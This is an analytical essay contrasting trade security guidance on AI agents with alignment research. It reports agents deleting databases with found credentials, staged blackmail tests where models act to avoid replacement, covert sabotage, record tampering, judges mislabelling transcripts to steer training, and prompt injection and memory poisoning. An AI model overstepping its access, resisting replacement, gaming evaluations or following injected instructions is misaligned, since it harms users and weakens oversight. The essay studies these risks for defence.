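# How Trade Literature and Alignment Research Frame AI Risk

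## What are the two literatures, and what does each mean by AI risk?

Trade literature and alignment research both deal with the risks of artificial intelligence, but they have different authors and mostly different readers. Trade literature is written for people who build, buy, secure or govern AI at work, and includes security lists, deployment guides, vendor white papers, management standards and certification syllabuses. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers and users intend, and how to detect when they do not. Both use the words "risk" and "safety", but often mean different things by them.

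### One deleted database

On 24 April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. An agent is an AI system that takes actions over many steps, through tools such as email, code or databases. This one was Cursor, a coding product, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. The account comes from PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, and appears in Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent was working in a test environment when it hit a credential problem. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway, which held both the live data and the backups. The deletion took nine seconds. Railway later restored the data.

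Security people treated this as a question of access. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, Darren Guccione of Keeper Security calls it "an access control failure", and Aaron Rose of Check Point wants every agent to have its own account, minimal permissions and an audit trail. Both firms sell security products. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a manual for practitioners, reduces the matter to two questions: "what could the agent reach, and what could reach the agent?" Questions like these lead quickly to remedies. Railway changed its programming interface to give customers 48 hours to undo a deletion, as its dashboard already did.

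The alignment question is why the model used a credential that nobody had given it when it met an obstacle. Anthropic had published evidence on this before the incident, in its February 2026 system card (a report of test results) for Claude Opus 4.6. Staff had asked the model to make a change on GitHub but had not logged it in. The model found another user's misplaced token and used it, aware that it belonged to someone else. On another occasion, to stop one process, it shut down every process the user had running. Anthropic discussed such "overly agentic" behaviour alongside reward hacking, which means scoring well on a training or test measure without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Yet Anthropic also tested the model on destructive actions, such as deleting data volumes, in more than a hundred coding scenarios, and rated it more cautious than its predecessor.

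Crane asked the agent for an explanation and got an apology, which is weak evidence. Alignment researchers try to do better by comparing what a model says with what it does. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) concerns an incident at the UK AI Security Institute in July 2026, in which an Anthropic model attacked a real person while stating that the person was simulated. The investigators recreated the situation and separately asked the model whether such an attack would harm someone real. It said yes, but still attacked in the recreated task. They concluded that its alignment training may not have generalised from answering questions to carrying out tasks.

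Tighter permissions would have protected PocketOS's data whatever the model's tendencies, so the security explanation is enough for this incident. But the next customer can't use it to predict whether the model will try to bypass its permissions.

### Who writes trade literature, and why

Volunteers write the most widely borrowed documents. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a nonprofit long known for its lists of web security flaws, and it now publishes similar lists for AI. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) describe hundreds of contributors and a review board that includes people from Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon's cloud business, and say they aim to give defenders a shared language. The item closest to alignment is "Rogue Agents". Their example is a July 2025 case, reported by Fortune (2025), in which a coding agent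 from the company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze on changes. Not all trade writers classify the case this way. *From Control Boundary to Insurance Claim* (2026) treats it as a failure to separate development authority from production authority, and puts PocketOS in the same class.

Vendors repackage the volunteers' work or compete with it. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic AI Top 10 Survival Guide*, which carries the company's Prisma product brand, recasts rogue agents as "autonomous insider threats". Cisco's researchers built their own scheme. In *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report*, Chang, Saade and colleagues (2025) sort threats into 19 attacker objectives, 40 techniques and 112 subtechniques, which customers can use to plan tests and spending. They also score existing frameworks on seven dimensions of coverage, and only Cisco's gets a yes on all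 seven.

Management standards come from public bodies and standards organisations, and they describe how an organisation should run its risk management process. The main American one is the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary document from 2023. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a White House plan of July 2025 told the institute to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change, and a revision is in progress. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, warns against confusing such a framework with a risk assessment, which identifies and rates the hazards of a particular system. A company could follow a sound management process without having assessed any of its systems well.

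Professional bodies write certification syllabuses, which set out what candidates must know to pass an exam. The International Association of Privacy Professionals, whose members handle data protection, has one for AI governance. Company disclosures have the narrowest purpose. Lawyers and finance staff write the risk sections of annual reports to tell investors what might hurt the business and to avoid lawsuits over omissions.

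Much of this comes from computer security and privacy compliance. Security specialists have long asked what an attacker could do to a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability, and Chang and colleagues define AI security in nearly the same terms, adding accountability. Compliance staff added concerns about regulators and penalties. OWASP's method for rating flaws combines both sets of concerns, listing "non-compliance" and "privacy violation" alongside financial damage as harms to a business.

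Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace alignment research to Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote about the danger that a machine far more capable than people would escape human control. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) turned this worry into five technical problems, including reward hacking and the supervision of systems whose work people cannot easily check. AI ethics, which studies bias and other present harms, developed as a largely separate field. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports a survey of 111 AI experts in which academics and industry professionals had rarely heard the theoretical terms of alignment research. Only 16% of the respondents, about 18 people, came from industry, so the survey is weak evidence about industry alone.

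### Likelihood times impact, or the system's own goals

NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a composite of an event's probability and the size of its consequences. OWASP writes the same idea as a formula:

Risk = Likelihood × Impact

To get the likelihood, a tester scores eight factors from 0 to 9 and takes the average. Four describe the attackers' skill, motive, opportunity and group size. The other four describe the flaw, such as how easy it is to find. An average below 3 is low, from 3 to just under 6 is medium, and 6 or above is high. The tester rates impact in the same way, then looks up the two ratings in a grid to find the overall severity. In OWASP's worked example, the likelihood is 4.375 (medium), the technical impact is 7.25 (high) and the business impact is 2.25 (low). The overall severity is low because the business impact takes precedence over the technical impact.

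The OWASP form does not fit the PocketOS incident because nobody attacked the company. If the agent is scored as the attacker, its motive gets 1, the lowest option, whereas a criminal expecting a large reward would get 9. That difference lowers the average by a full point, even though the agent's lack of motive protected nobody. OWASP designed the method for application security and points readers to more mature alternatives, so the problem is applying it to agents. NIST's definition of risk does not require an attacker, and it includes harm to society and the planet as well as to the organisation. NIST lets organisations decide how much risk to accept, but says that development and deployment should stop where catastrophic risks are present.

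An attacker-based view affects what a company records. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (2026), whose title refers to the public catalogue of known software flaws, describes three developers who ran coding agents with the approval step switched off. Two of the agents deleted tables in production databases. The tables were temporary and the developers meant to rebuild them, so the organisation saw the deletions as authorised and harmless, not as a security incident. With the same permissions on another task, the agents could have destroyed something that mattered. One anonymous vignette cannot show how common this is, but research had a similar gap. According to *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026), earlier work on AI-written code examined malicious exploitation extensively, but no study had mapped the full range of failures that can happen without an attacker.

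Alignment researchers ask whether an AI system's own goals are right, and whether anyone could tell if they were wrong. They call the failure misalignment, meaning that the system acts against the goals or values of its designers or users, with or without an attacker. An analyst could in principle multiply the probability of misalignment by the harm it would cause, but the probability is hard to estimate, because test results are only a good guide if the system behaves the same way in use. In *Security practices in AI development*, Spelda and Stritecky (2025) compare the problem with ordinary software. Even a simple program has too many possible paths to test them all, so a clean test record can support a prediction but can't guarantee it. They add that the problem is worse for deceptively aligned models, which will break their alignment whatever the tests showed. For such a model, passing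 more tests may add almost no evidence of alignment. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) accordingly argues that alignment needs worst-case evidence, whereas mainstream AI research reports averages.

Khlaaf has a serious objection to treating alignment as safety. In safety engineering, what designers want from a system is a requirement, and safety concerns the harm the system may do even when it meets its requirements. For example, a self-driving car is required to get into the correct lane before a turn, but it could do so and still be unsafe if it forced other drivers to brake or swerve hard. The objection refutes the view that an aligned system needs no further risk assessment, but it does not address the worry that a system will pursue something its designers never asked for.

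Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose separating the two fields by intent, with safety covering unintended failures and security covering deliberate attacks. They use the analogy of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, exposes random corruption, but an enemy who alters the message can recompute the checksum, so defending against enemies takes cryptography. The division is useful for most cases, but it poorly fits scheming, in which a model appears to comply while covertly pursuing another goal. Their definition makes scheming a safety problem because no outsider is attacking, yet a scheming model would deliberately try to defeat checks, as an attacker would.

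### Three words that change meaning

The meaning of "safety" shifts the most. Chang and colleagues define AI safety broadly enough to include human values, but the part of their taxonomy that applies the definition covers "harmful and toxic content" in 25 categories. Under that usage, a filter on a chatbot's answers is a safety measure. It would hardly count as one in the older usage that Lin and colleagues describe, where safety meant "protecting humanity from powerful AI systems".

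The two literatures differ on what should align, and with what. NIST wants risk practices to "align with applicable laws, regulations, and norms", so it is the organisation that has to align. Khlaaf takes a definition from the alignment literature that refers to systems whose "goals and behaviors can be assured to align with human values". Work on coding agents has begun to use the word in a sense between these two. In *Agentic process evidence* (2026), "task-alignment" is a check in which the operator compares the record of what an agent did with the task and the declared policy. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), an analysis of 20,574 real sessions, counts it as misalignment when an agent breaks a developer's constraints, which can be judged without a theory of the model's goals. In one session, the agent repeatedly changed a login system's configuration and, by the developer's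 account, destroyed user data.

Red teaming began as an exercise against an organisation. In cybersecurity, Khlaaf writes, it tests the "capability to detect and respond to a staged adversarial attack", which means testing staff and alarms as well as software. AI developers use the term for adversarial testing of a model, which Spelda and Stritecky describe as "attempting to find gaps left behind by the alignment method". The developers then retrain the model on what they found. A buyer who reads that a vendor has red-teamed its product should ask which exercise took place, because the AI kind may not test the buyer's own ability to notice an attack.

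### A list of 24 risks

Comparing documents with such different vocabularies requires a common list of risks, and the MIT AI Risk Repository has one. For *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) looked for documents that propose a general classification of AI risks. Their search and first round of consultation produced 17,288 records, of which they kept 43, and later suggestions from experts brought the total to 74 frameworks. They extracted 1,725 risks from these frameworks and tried to sort them into an existing taxonomy, which they revised until the risks fit. The final taxonomy has seven domains and 24 subdomains. Subdomain 2.2 covers security vulnerabilities and attacks, and subdomain 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", covers misalignment.

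The average framework in the collection covers 8 of the 24 risks, and none covers more than 20, so it is not unusual for a trade document to leave out risk 7.1. The omission is significant only if it recurs across many documents.

The list has weaknesses as a standard for comparison. It does not record how likely or severe a risk is, or how risks interact. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether outside coders would sort risks as they did, which matters because a reader could defend placing PocketOS under 7.1, 2.2 or 7.3 (lack of capability or robustness). Slattery's team also excluded documents on a single category of risk, which on its face rules out a list devoted to security. The taxonomy loses detail because most of Cisco's 112 subtechniques would fall under 2.2 and count once. It also inherits the gaps in its sources, only 7% of which mention risks from several AI systems interacting.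 *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a rival scheme for auditors, adds that the repository does not show how to measure any of the risks it lists.

No published study appears to code trade documents and alignment papers side by side, so a comparison has to rely on indirect evidence, the best of which is the documents themselves. The MIT AI Risk Initiative has used a language model to sort more than 1,000 laws, standards and other governance documents by the risks they cover, but most are American, and the initiative calls the patterns indicative until it has validated them. Other researchers have studied the risks that large companies disclose. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (2026) reviews 161 empirical studies of practitioners, but their methods, such as interviews, surveys and workshops, are more informative about people at work than about what they read. The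 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds a lack of evidence on how AI companies fit their frontier safety frameworks, the policies they write for their most capable models, into the rest of their risk management. Incidents also provide some evidence, but the public record of the PocketOS incident comes largely from the company's founder and from Railway. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* acknowledges that its evidence on containing agents consists of incident reports and single organisations' accounts, with no controlled comparison of the practices it recommends.

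## What do alignment researchers fear, and on what evidence?

Alignment researchers fear that training will give an AI system a goal its developers did not intend, and that a sufficiently capable system will pursue that goal against their wishes. Some expect this to end in human extinction. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) set out the view of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, that AI progress will not stop at human ability, that systems beyond it will very likely pursue goals, and that with anything like present methods those goals will very likely be wrong. Others are less certain of disaster. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025) that most current models are "pretty well aligned", but he remained very worried about future ones.

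The fear is therefore mostly a forecast. Experiments on current models can test whether the mechanisms it depends on exist, but they can't confirm the forecast itself.

### How training can produce an unintended goal

Developers train a modern AI model rather than writing a goal into it. The model attempts tasks many times, a computer or human rater scores the attempts, and the developers adjust the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score has to be quick to produce, so it stands in for what the developers want. Training strengthens whatever behaviour scored well, even if it scored well for the wrong reason.

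A company might train a customer support agent on 100 tickets and score it by how many stay closed for a week. One version of the agent works on every problem and solves 70, and those tickets stay closed. Another version closes all 100 with a polite message. Twenty customers reopen their tickets by writing back and the rest give up, so this version scores 80 without solving anything. Training on this score favours the second version, although the company would prefer the first. This is called reward hacking, and it can happen without the agent being hostile to the company or even understanding what the company wanted. The developers could change the score, for instance to customer satisfaction ratings, but those are also a stand-in for what the company wants, and an agent could raise them by pestering customers.

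An AI agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training is scored perfectly. Suppose staff check every solution by hand, but every support ticket in training comes from the account holder. An agent that learns to serve the account holder and one that learns to serve whoever is typing will get identical scores, however long the training lasts. Their behaviour will differ only after release, when a stranger asks for a new password. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation. The system keeps its skills in new conditions but applies them to a goal that only coincided with the intended one during training. The remedy is more varied training cases, but developers must first work out which cases are missing.

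Neither agent is hiding anything, so neither is scheming. The argument that AI systems might scheme starts from instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main objective. A system can no longer achieve its goal once it has been switched off or retrained, so almost any goal gives it a reason to avoid both. If the system also knows that its developers would correct the goal if they discovered it, then behaving well under observation protects the goal. The argument applies only to a system that has aims beyond its current task, understands its own situation, and is skilled enough to keep up the appearance, and the support agent that closes tickets too early meets none of these conditions.

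A schemer would also have to recognise when people are watching. This is one reason researchers look for evaluation awareness, meaning signs that a model can detect when it is being tested. Such signs make good results harder to interpret, but they do not prove scheming, since a model may recognise a test simply because the test is unrealistic.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

In 2025 Anthropic tested whether 16 models from several developers would act against an employer. Each model played an email assistant at a fictional company, where it could read the company's correspondence and send messages without approval. In the main version, its instructions were to serve American interests. The emails then revealed that a new executive favoured a more global strategy, would replace the assistant later that day, and was having an affair. Although nobody suggested blackmail, Claude Opus 4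 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each attempted it in 96 of 100 runs, GPT-4.1 in 80, GPT-4o in 15 and Llama 4 Maverick in none. Anthropic compared such a model to a trusted employee who turns against the company, a comparison some security vendors also use to explain OWASP's "rogue agents".

When the researchers removed both the threat of replacement and the conflict over goals from this scenario, no model blackmailed anyone. With the threat alone, Claude Opus 4 still did so in 86% of runs, but GPT-4.1's rate fell from 80% to zero. In a separate scenario, the researchers guaranteed the assistant's position and kept only the conflict over goals. Every model leaked confidential blueprints to a competitor, at rates from 4% of runs for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 100% for three other models, so a drive for self-preservation cannot be the whole explanation. Even with explicit instructions against such conduct,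 Claude Opus 4 still resorted to blackmail in 37% of runs, down from 96%.

The setting was very artificial. The researchers revised the prompts repeatedly to make two Claude models misbehave more often, and they ruled out harmless options by specifying that colleagues had already tried to persuade the executive and that the rest of the board could not be reached. The main version also gave the model the conflicting goal in its instructions, so it tested how far a model will go to pursue an assigned goal, not whether training produces unintended goals. The version with only a threat comes closer to testing that, because the model had no assigned goal and its replacement would have had the same priorities.

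### Sabotage, fraud and false labels

Anthropic later reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) tested 14 newer models from six developers for other failures. For the agent scenarios, they ran each model 20 times and had another model classify the transcripts.

In one scenario, a model working as a research agent in a fictional AI laboratory had objected to an experiment that it believed would stop an AI system from withdrawing consent, and the project leader had overruled it. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered with the experiment in 19 of 20 runs and concealed what it had done in 11 of them. This is much closer to scheming than the blackmail was. The other 11 models intervened covertly only once in 220 runs. Open interference was common, however. Claude Opus 4.6 overrode its instructions and told the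 team in 13 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in 7.

Twenty runs is a small sample. With the type of confidence interval that Lynch and colleagues use, 11 covert cases in 20 runs are compatible with a true rate from about 34% to 74%. A model with no covert cases in 20 runs could have a true rate of up to 16%, so the clean records are not very reassuring.

In another scenario, the founder of a failing startup asked an agent to tidy up the company's records in a way that hid a $35,000 payment to the founder. DeepSeek V4 tampered with records in all 20 runs, GPT-5.5 in 13 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. Lynch and colleagues classify this as harmful compliance, which they separate from cases where a model acts on a motive of its own. But in some runs GPT-5.5 also acted on its own motive, disobeying the founder and warning the investors using private information from the founder's laptop. Under OpenAI's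 published rules, its models should refuse the request in this situation without blowing the whistle.

The best-controlled experiment tested models that grade other models. AI companies increasingly rely on such judges, whose labels may determine what goes into training. The researchers collected 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, such as a request to help with political surveillance. They asked each judge whether the model had followed its operator's instructions, so the correct label was always "non-compliant". They then varied one sentence about what would happen to the labels.

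Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls when the prompt stated that training would discourage the behaviour in "non-compliant" transcripts, compared with 16.7% when the prompt stated that training would discourage "compliant" behaviour instead. The same change reduced Claude Opus 4.8's error rate from 74.4% to 3.3%. The transcripts stayed the same, so the stated consequence must have caused the difference. A stricter definition of compliance cut Mythos Preview's error rate to 6.7%, but in most calls it then gave no usable label, usually because it refused. Even with an explicit option to decline, Opus 4.8 still gave the wrong label in 16.7% of calls.

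Models from other developers made far fewer errors on the original version, between 1.1% and 14.4%. That comparison is unfair to Anthropic, because the researchers chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important. The setting is still less contrived than the blackmail scenario, because models already grade transcripts. It also presents a worse problem than the support agent example, where the score was only a poor measure of what the company wanted, because here the model producing the score changed it to influence the training.

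### Do staged tests predict ordinary use?

A sceptic can accept all these numbers and still doubt that they matter to a company using an AI agent. The risk in ordinary use depends on two quantities:

Rate of harm = how often the situation arises × how often the agent then misbehaves

The experiments estimate only how often models misbehave in a given situation, and only for situations that researchers selected because models failed in them. Nobody has measured how often such situations arise in real use. A 96% blackmail rate in the laboratory is therefore compatible with a negligible rate in real offices. Anthropic itself thinks that none of the exact scenarios is likely to occur. The models may also have responded as they did because the scenarios looked like fiction.

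Anthropic tried to check whether Claude Opus 4 was only playing along with a test by telling it to decide, before acting, whether it was in one. Over 500 runs, the model called the situation a test 64.8% of the time and blackmailed the executive in 6.5% of those runs. It called the situation real 21.4% of the time and blackmailed in 55.1% of those runs. A model that was only playing along would be expected to blackmail more often when it called the situation a test. But the researchers could not assign the model's beliefs at random, and a model already heading towards blackmail might be more likely to write that the situation was real. Anthropic also acknowledges that the model's written reasoning may differ from the process that produced its behaviour. The laboratory scenario of 2026 showed no similar pattern. Gemini 3.1 Pro mentioned a possible test in 12 of its 20 runs, and covertly sabotaged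 the experiment in 7 of those 12 and in 4 of the other 8.

Incidents outside the staged scenarios are a better answer to the sceptic. In 2025 Anthropic knew of no real case of the behaviour it had tested, but a year later Lynch and colleagues cited one. A volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a library for drawing charts, rejected code from an autonomous agent, and the agent published a personal attack to make the maintainer reverse the decision.

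Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security evaluations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given the models access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes such incidents partly to poor operational security. It also names two alignment problems, motivated reasoning and a willingness to cause harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and says earlier system cards had described both. If so, testing had identified the tendencies before they affected outsiders.

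These incidents are still weak evidence of how often such behavior occurs. Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe, which suggests that such break-ins are rare. However, the transcripts came mostly from its own testing and training, and it looked for signs of internet access, so it would have missed a false label or a doctored company record. The models had also been running without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

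The evidence closest to a deployer's situation is more mundane. In both the PocketOS deletion and the misplaced-token case at Anthropic, an agent overstepped its authority to finish an assigned task. This kind of overreach has now appeared in both tests and everyday work, while the evidence that models hide goals of their own comes almost entirely from staged scenarios.

### How serious was the risk in late 2026?

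Anthropic has published its own assessments of the risk, and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, has reviewed them. METR (2025) examined a report in which Anthropic called the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 very low but not negligible. A year later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. Anthropic argues that the models probably lack strong abilities to act covertly, that severe misalignment throughout a model's behaviour would probably have been noticed, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm from milder kinds. It also says it could be wrong, for example if evaluation awareness is more common than it believes or if dangerous tendencies appear suddenly as models grow.

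In METR's October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed, as a best guess, that the risk was low. But they attributed this mostly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to the safeguards or alignment training. They found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version made its monitoring look weaker than the published evidence suggested. The review was fairly light, relying only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed its publication but made no redactions, and a company with that power has little reason to allow criticism it could show to be wrong.

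Reassurance based on AI's limited capabilities lasts only while those capabilities stay limited. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, examined a separate danger, that AI could speed up AI research. METR had much wider access to private data for this review. It again agreed that catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

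Better test scores would not settle the matter either. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that outsiders can't easily tell whether training has simply taught models to game the companies' alignment benchmarks, which would be a form of reward hacking. A model's blackmail rate can fall because the model is less willing to blackmail people or because it is better at recognising blackmail tests, and the rate alone does not distinguish the two.

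### Why experts disagree

Severin Field's survey of AI experts, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that about 77% thought technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43% thought people generally overstate those risks. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), safety researchers averaged 1.57 on the claim that the risks are overstated, while industry professionals averaged 3.57. On the claim that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, safety researchers averaged 1.29 and industry professionals 2.71. Field sees two worldviews behind the answers, one that treats AI as a controllable tool and one that treats it as an uncontrollable agent.

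Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with alignment research. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight", which refers to supervising systems more capable than people, 15% thought we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest. But people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about it, so their worry could explain their familiarity. Familiarity with instrumental convergence also explained only about 5% of the variation in whether respondents thought the risks overstated. When Field gave participants a short text to read, their opinions barely changed. A few minutes' reading is a weak test, but the result does not support the idea that sceptics merely lack information.

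Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied. About ten of the respondents were safety researchers, mostly from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, so their averages may not represent safety researchers as a whole. The abstract also wrongly states that 21% of experts had heard of instrumental convergence. That is the share who knew it well or fairly well, while 63% had never heard of it or had heard only the name.

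Safety researchers also disagree with one another. *Big Picture AI Safety* reports on interviews with 17 of them in 2023 and early 2024. Seven accepted to some degree that a misaligned AI might take over, and two explicitly rejected the idea. Some worried more about extreme inequality or a gradual loss of human influence, and some thought the field had relied too heavily on theoretical argument. All 17 already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part, so the interviews probably missed the most skeptical and most pessimistic views.

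AI ethics researchers have a different complaint. They argue that work on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention away from people AI is already harming. Roytburg and Miller call this the distraction argument. More laboratory evidence of scheming would not answer it, because the dispute is about priorities.

Part of the disagreement is about capabilities, which events can settle. Only 27% of Field's respondents thought existing machine-learning methods could produce systems better than the best human scientists at scientific and technical research. Safety researchers found this much more plausible than academics did, with averages of 3.57 and 2.40. People who expect current methods to stall can regard a blackmailing chatbot as a defect in a limited product, while those who expect the methods to succeed see an early warning about systems that people may be unable to correct.

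## What do security lists and deployment guides tell builders to guard against?

Before launching an AI agent, a company needs to know what to fix, but it does not have to settle whether future systems will escape human control. Security lists and deployment guides mostly recommend limiting what an agent can reach and do, so that a failure causes little damage. These limits help whether an attacker has tricked the agent, the agent has made a mistake, or it is pursuing an aim that nobody gave it. The lists and guides cover attackers most and an agent's own aims least.

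OWASP publishes two of these lists. The Top 10 for LLM Applications covers software that contains a large language model (LLM). The Top 10 for Agentic Applications covers models that use tools, keep memories and act. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) distinguishes models that are components from models that are actors, and adds that builders of agents need both lists. Invicti, like most firms that explain the lists, sells security products.

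### Ten ways an agent can fail

OWASP (2025) released the agentic list on 9 December. Sotiropoulos and colleagues, who led the work, sum up each entry in a sentence and attach a real incident to most of them. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, OWASP's remedies include limits on what agents may do, strict checks on inputs, least privilege and human oversight. Six security agencies from five countries give more specific controls for most of the same failures in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). They recommend OWASP's work as a starting point for threat modelling, which means listing who or what might cause harm and how.

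Agent Goal Hijack is first on the list. An attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page, and the agent follows them as though its user had written them. Security specialists call this prompt injection. EchoLeak, a flaw from 2025, let attackers use hidden instructions to extract data without the victim clicking on anything.

The weakness arises because a language model receives instructions and data as a single stream of text. A database program can send its commands and its users' data separately, so the database never runs data as a command. Every defence for a language model therefore "lowers probability without reaching zero", as Jason Soroko of the security firm Sectigo told ReversingLabs. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The agencies still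 recommend filters, but they also want agents to weigh how far they can trust the source of an instruction, and want a person to approve any high-impact action.

Memory and Context Poisoning is a similar attack that lasts longer, because many agents keep notes between sessions and a false instruction in those notes can affect every later task in which the agent reads them. The agencies advise operators to monitor an agent's use of memory as well as its prompts, tool calls and decisions. Unexpected Code Execution concerns agents that write and run programs. Palo Alto Networks describes "crafted prompts or poisoned inputs" that cause the agent to produce or run unsafe code. The usual protection is a sandbox, an isolated environment from which the code cannot reach live systems.

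Attackers can also exploit an agent's connections to tools and to other agents. Agents load tools and other components while running, and an attacker can publish a harmful tool under a name that resembles a trusted one. OWASP calls this Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities. The agencies recommend an approved list of tools and versions, and neutral wording in tool descriptions, because agents choose tools with persuasive descriptions more often. In Insecure Inter-Agent Communication, an attacker forges a message from one agent to another. The agencies recommend that both agents prove their identity cryptographically before they exchange anything.

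Two risks concern an agent's authority. In Tool Misuse, an agent does damage with a tool it is allowed to use, and in Identity and Privilege Abuse, it acts with credentials that take it beyond its intended scope. TechRepublic explains that many agents inherit the credentials of a person or another system, which makes it hard to establish who did what and gives attackers a way to gain further rights. A common version is the "confused deputy", in which someone with few permissions gets an agent with many to act for them. The agencies advise giving every agent its own identity, using credentials that expire when the job ends, and checking permission at each request. If permission is checked only at start-up, an agent may keep access it should no longer have after circumstances change.

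Cascading Failures happen when an error passes from one agent to the next. Straiker's *OWASP Just Released Its First Top 10 for Agentic AI* describes one agent's hallucination spreading until the whole system stops. In the agencies' scenario, a small coordination flaw makes a group of agents replan and hand off the same tasks repeatedly until resources run short. Some agents then invent outputs, which others accept as true. Isolating agents from one another and capping their resource use both limit the spread.

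In Human-Agent Trust Exploitation, a person approves a harmful action because the agent explained it convincingly. This weakens human approval, one of OWASP's remedies for the other entries, because it offers little protection if the reviewer relies on the agent's account. The agencies want operators to check critical outputs against several sources. They also say that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

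The tenth entry, Rogue Agents, covers agents whose behaviour departs harmfully from what their operators intended. For this risk, the agencies advise comparing an agent's conduct with a normal baseline and automatically cutting its permissions when it does something unexpected.

### How many of the ten need an attacker?

Going by the descriptions above, five of the ten entries cover failures that require an attacker: Agent Goal Hijack, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities, Unexpected Code Execution, Memory and Context Poisoning, and Insecure Inter-Agent Communication. The other five cover failures that can start from either an attack or an ordinary fault.

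The count depends partly on who describes the entries. Palo Alto Networks writes that "attackers exploit user overtrust", whereas Sotiropoulos and colleagues mention only the agent's "confident, polished explanations". Straiker describes Cascading Failures and Rogue Agents without any attacker, but *Rogue agents*, a training page from another vendor, Snyk, defines them as "malicious or compromised". So one or two entries could reasonably be counted either way. Even on Straiker's reading, an attacker could cause eight of the ten.

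The PocketOS deletion fits both Tool Misuse and Identity and Privilege Abuse, although nobody attacked the company. When OWASP launched the list, it said these two entries and goal hijacking show "how attackers can subvert agent capabilities". The remedies would have helped PocketOS anyway, so the emphasis on attackers matters more for testing. A team that tests its agent only with hostile inputs will not learn what the agent does when an ordinary task meets an obstacle.

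### Least agency

OWASP's main addition to older security advice is a principle it calls least agency, which Aikido, another vendor, explains as granting agents only the autonomy they need for "safe, bounded tasks". It extends least privilege, under which a person or program gets only the access its task needs. An agent that issues refunds needs access to the payment system, so least privilege allows it in. Least agency also restricts what the agent may decide alone. The company might let it issue up to 100 refunds a day of no more than $50 each, and send larger ones to a member of staff. The most the company can lose by this route in a day is then:

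100 × $50 = $5,000

This ceiling holds even if the company doesn't know whether a customer has tricked the agent, the agent has misread the refund policy, or the agent is handing out money to improve its satisfaction score.

Limits on an agent's account do not contain the agent if it finds another way to get access. Narrow limits on the PocketOS agent's own account would not have stopped the deletion, because the agent used a token it had found elsewhere. The token should also have had narrow limits, or been stored where the agent could not find it.

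OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes the corresponding failure in the LLM list and traces it to excessive functionality, permissions or autonomy. An assistant meant to summarise one manager's email has excessive functionality if its email tool can also delete messages, excessive permissions if it can open everyone's inbox, and excessive autonomy if it can send replies without asking. A builder can correct each of these problems without changing the model.

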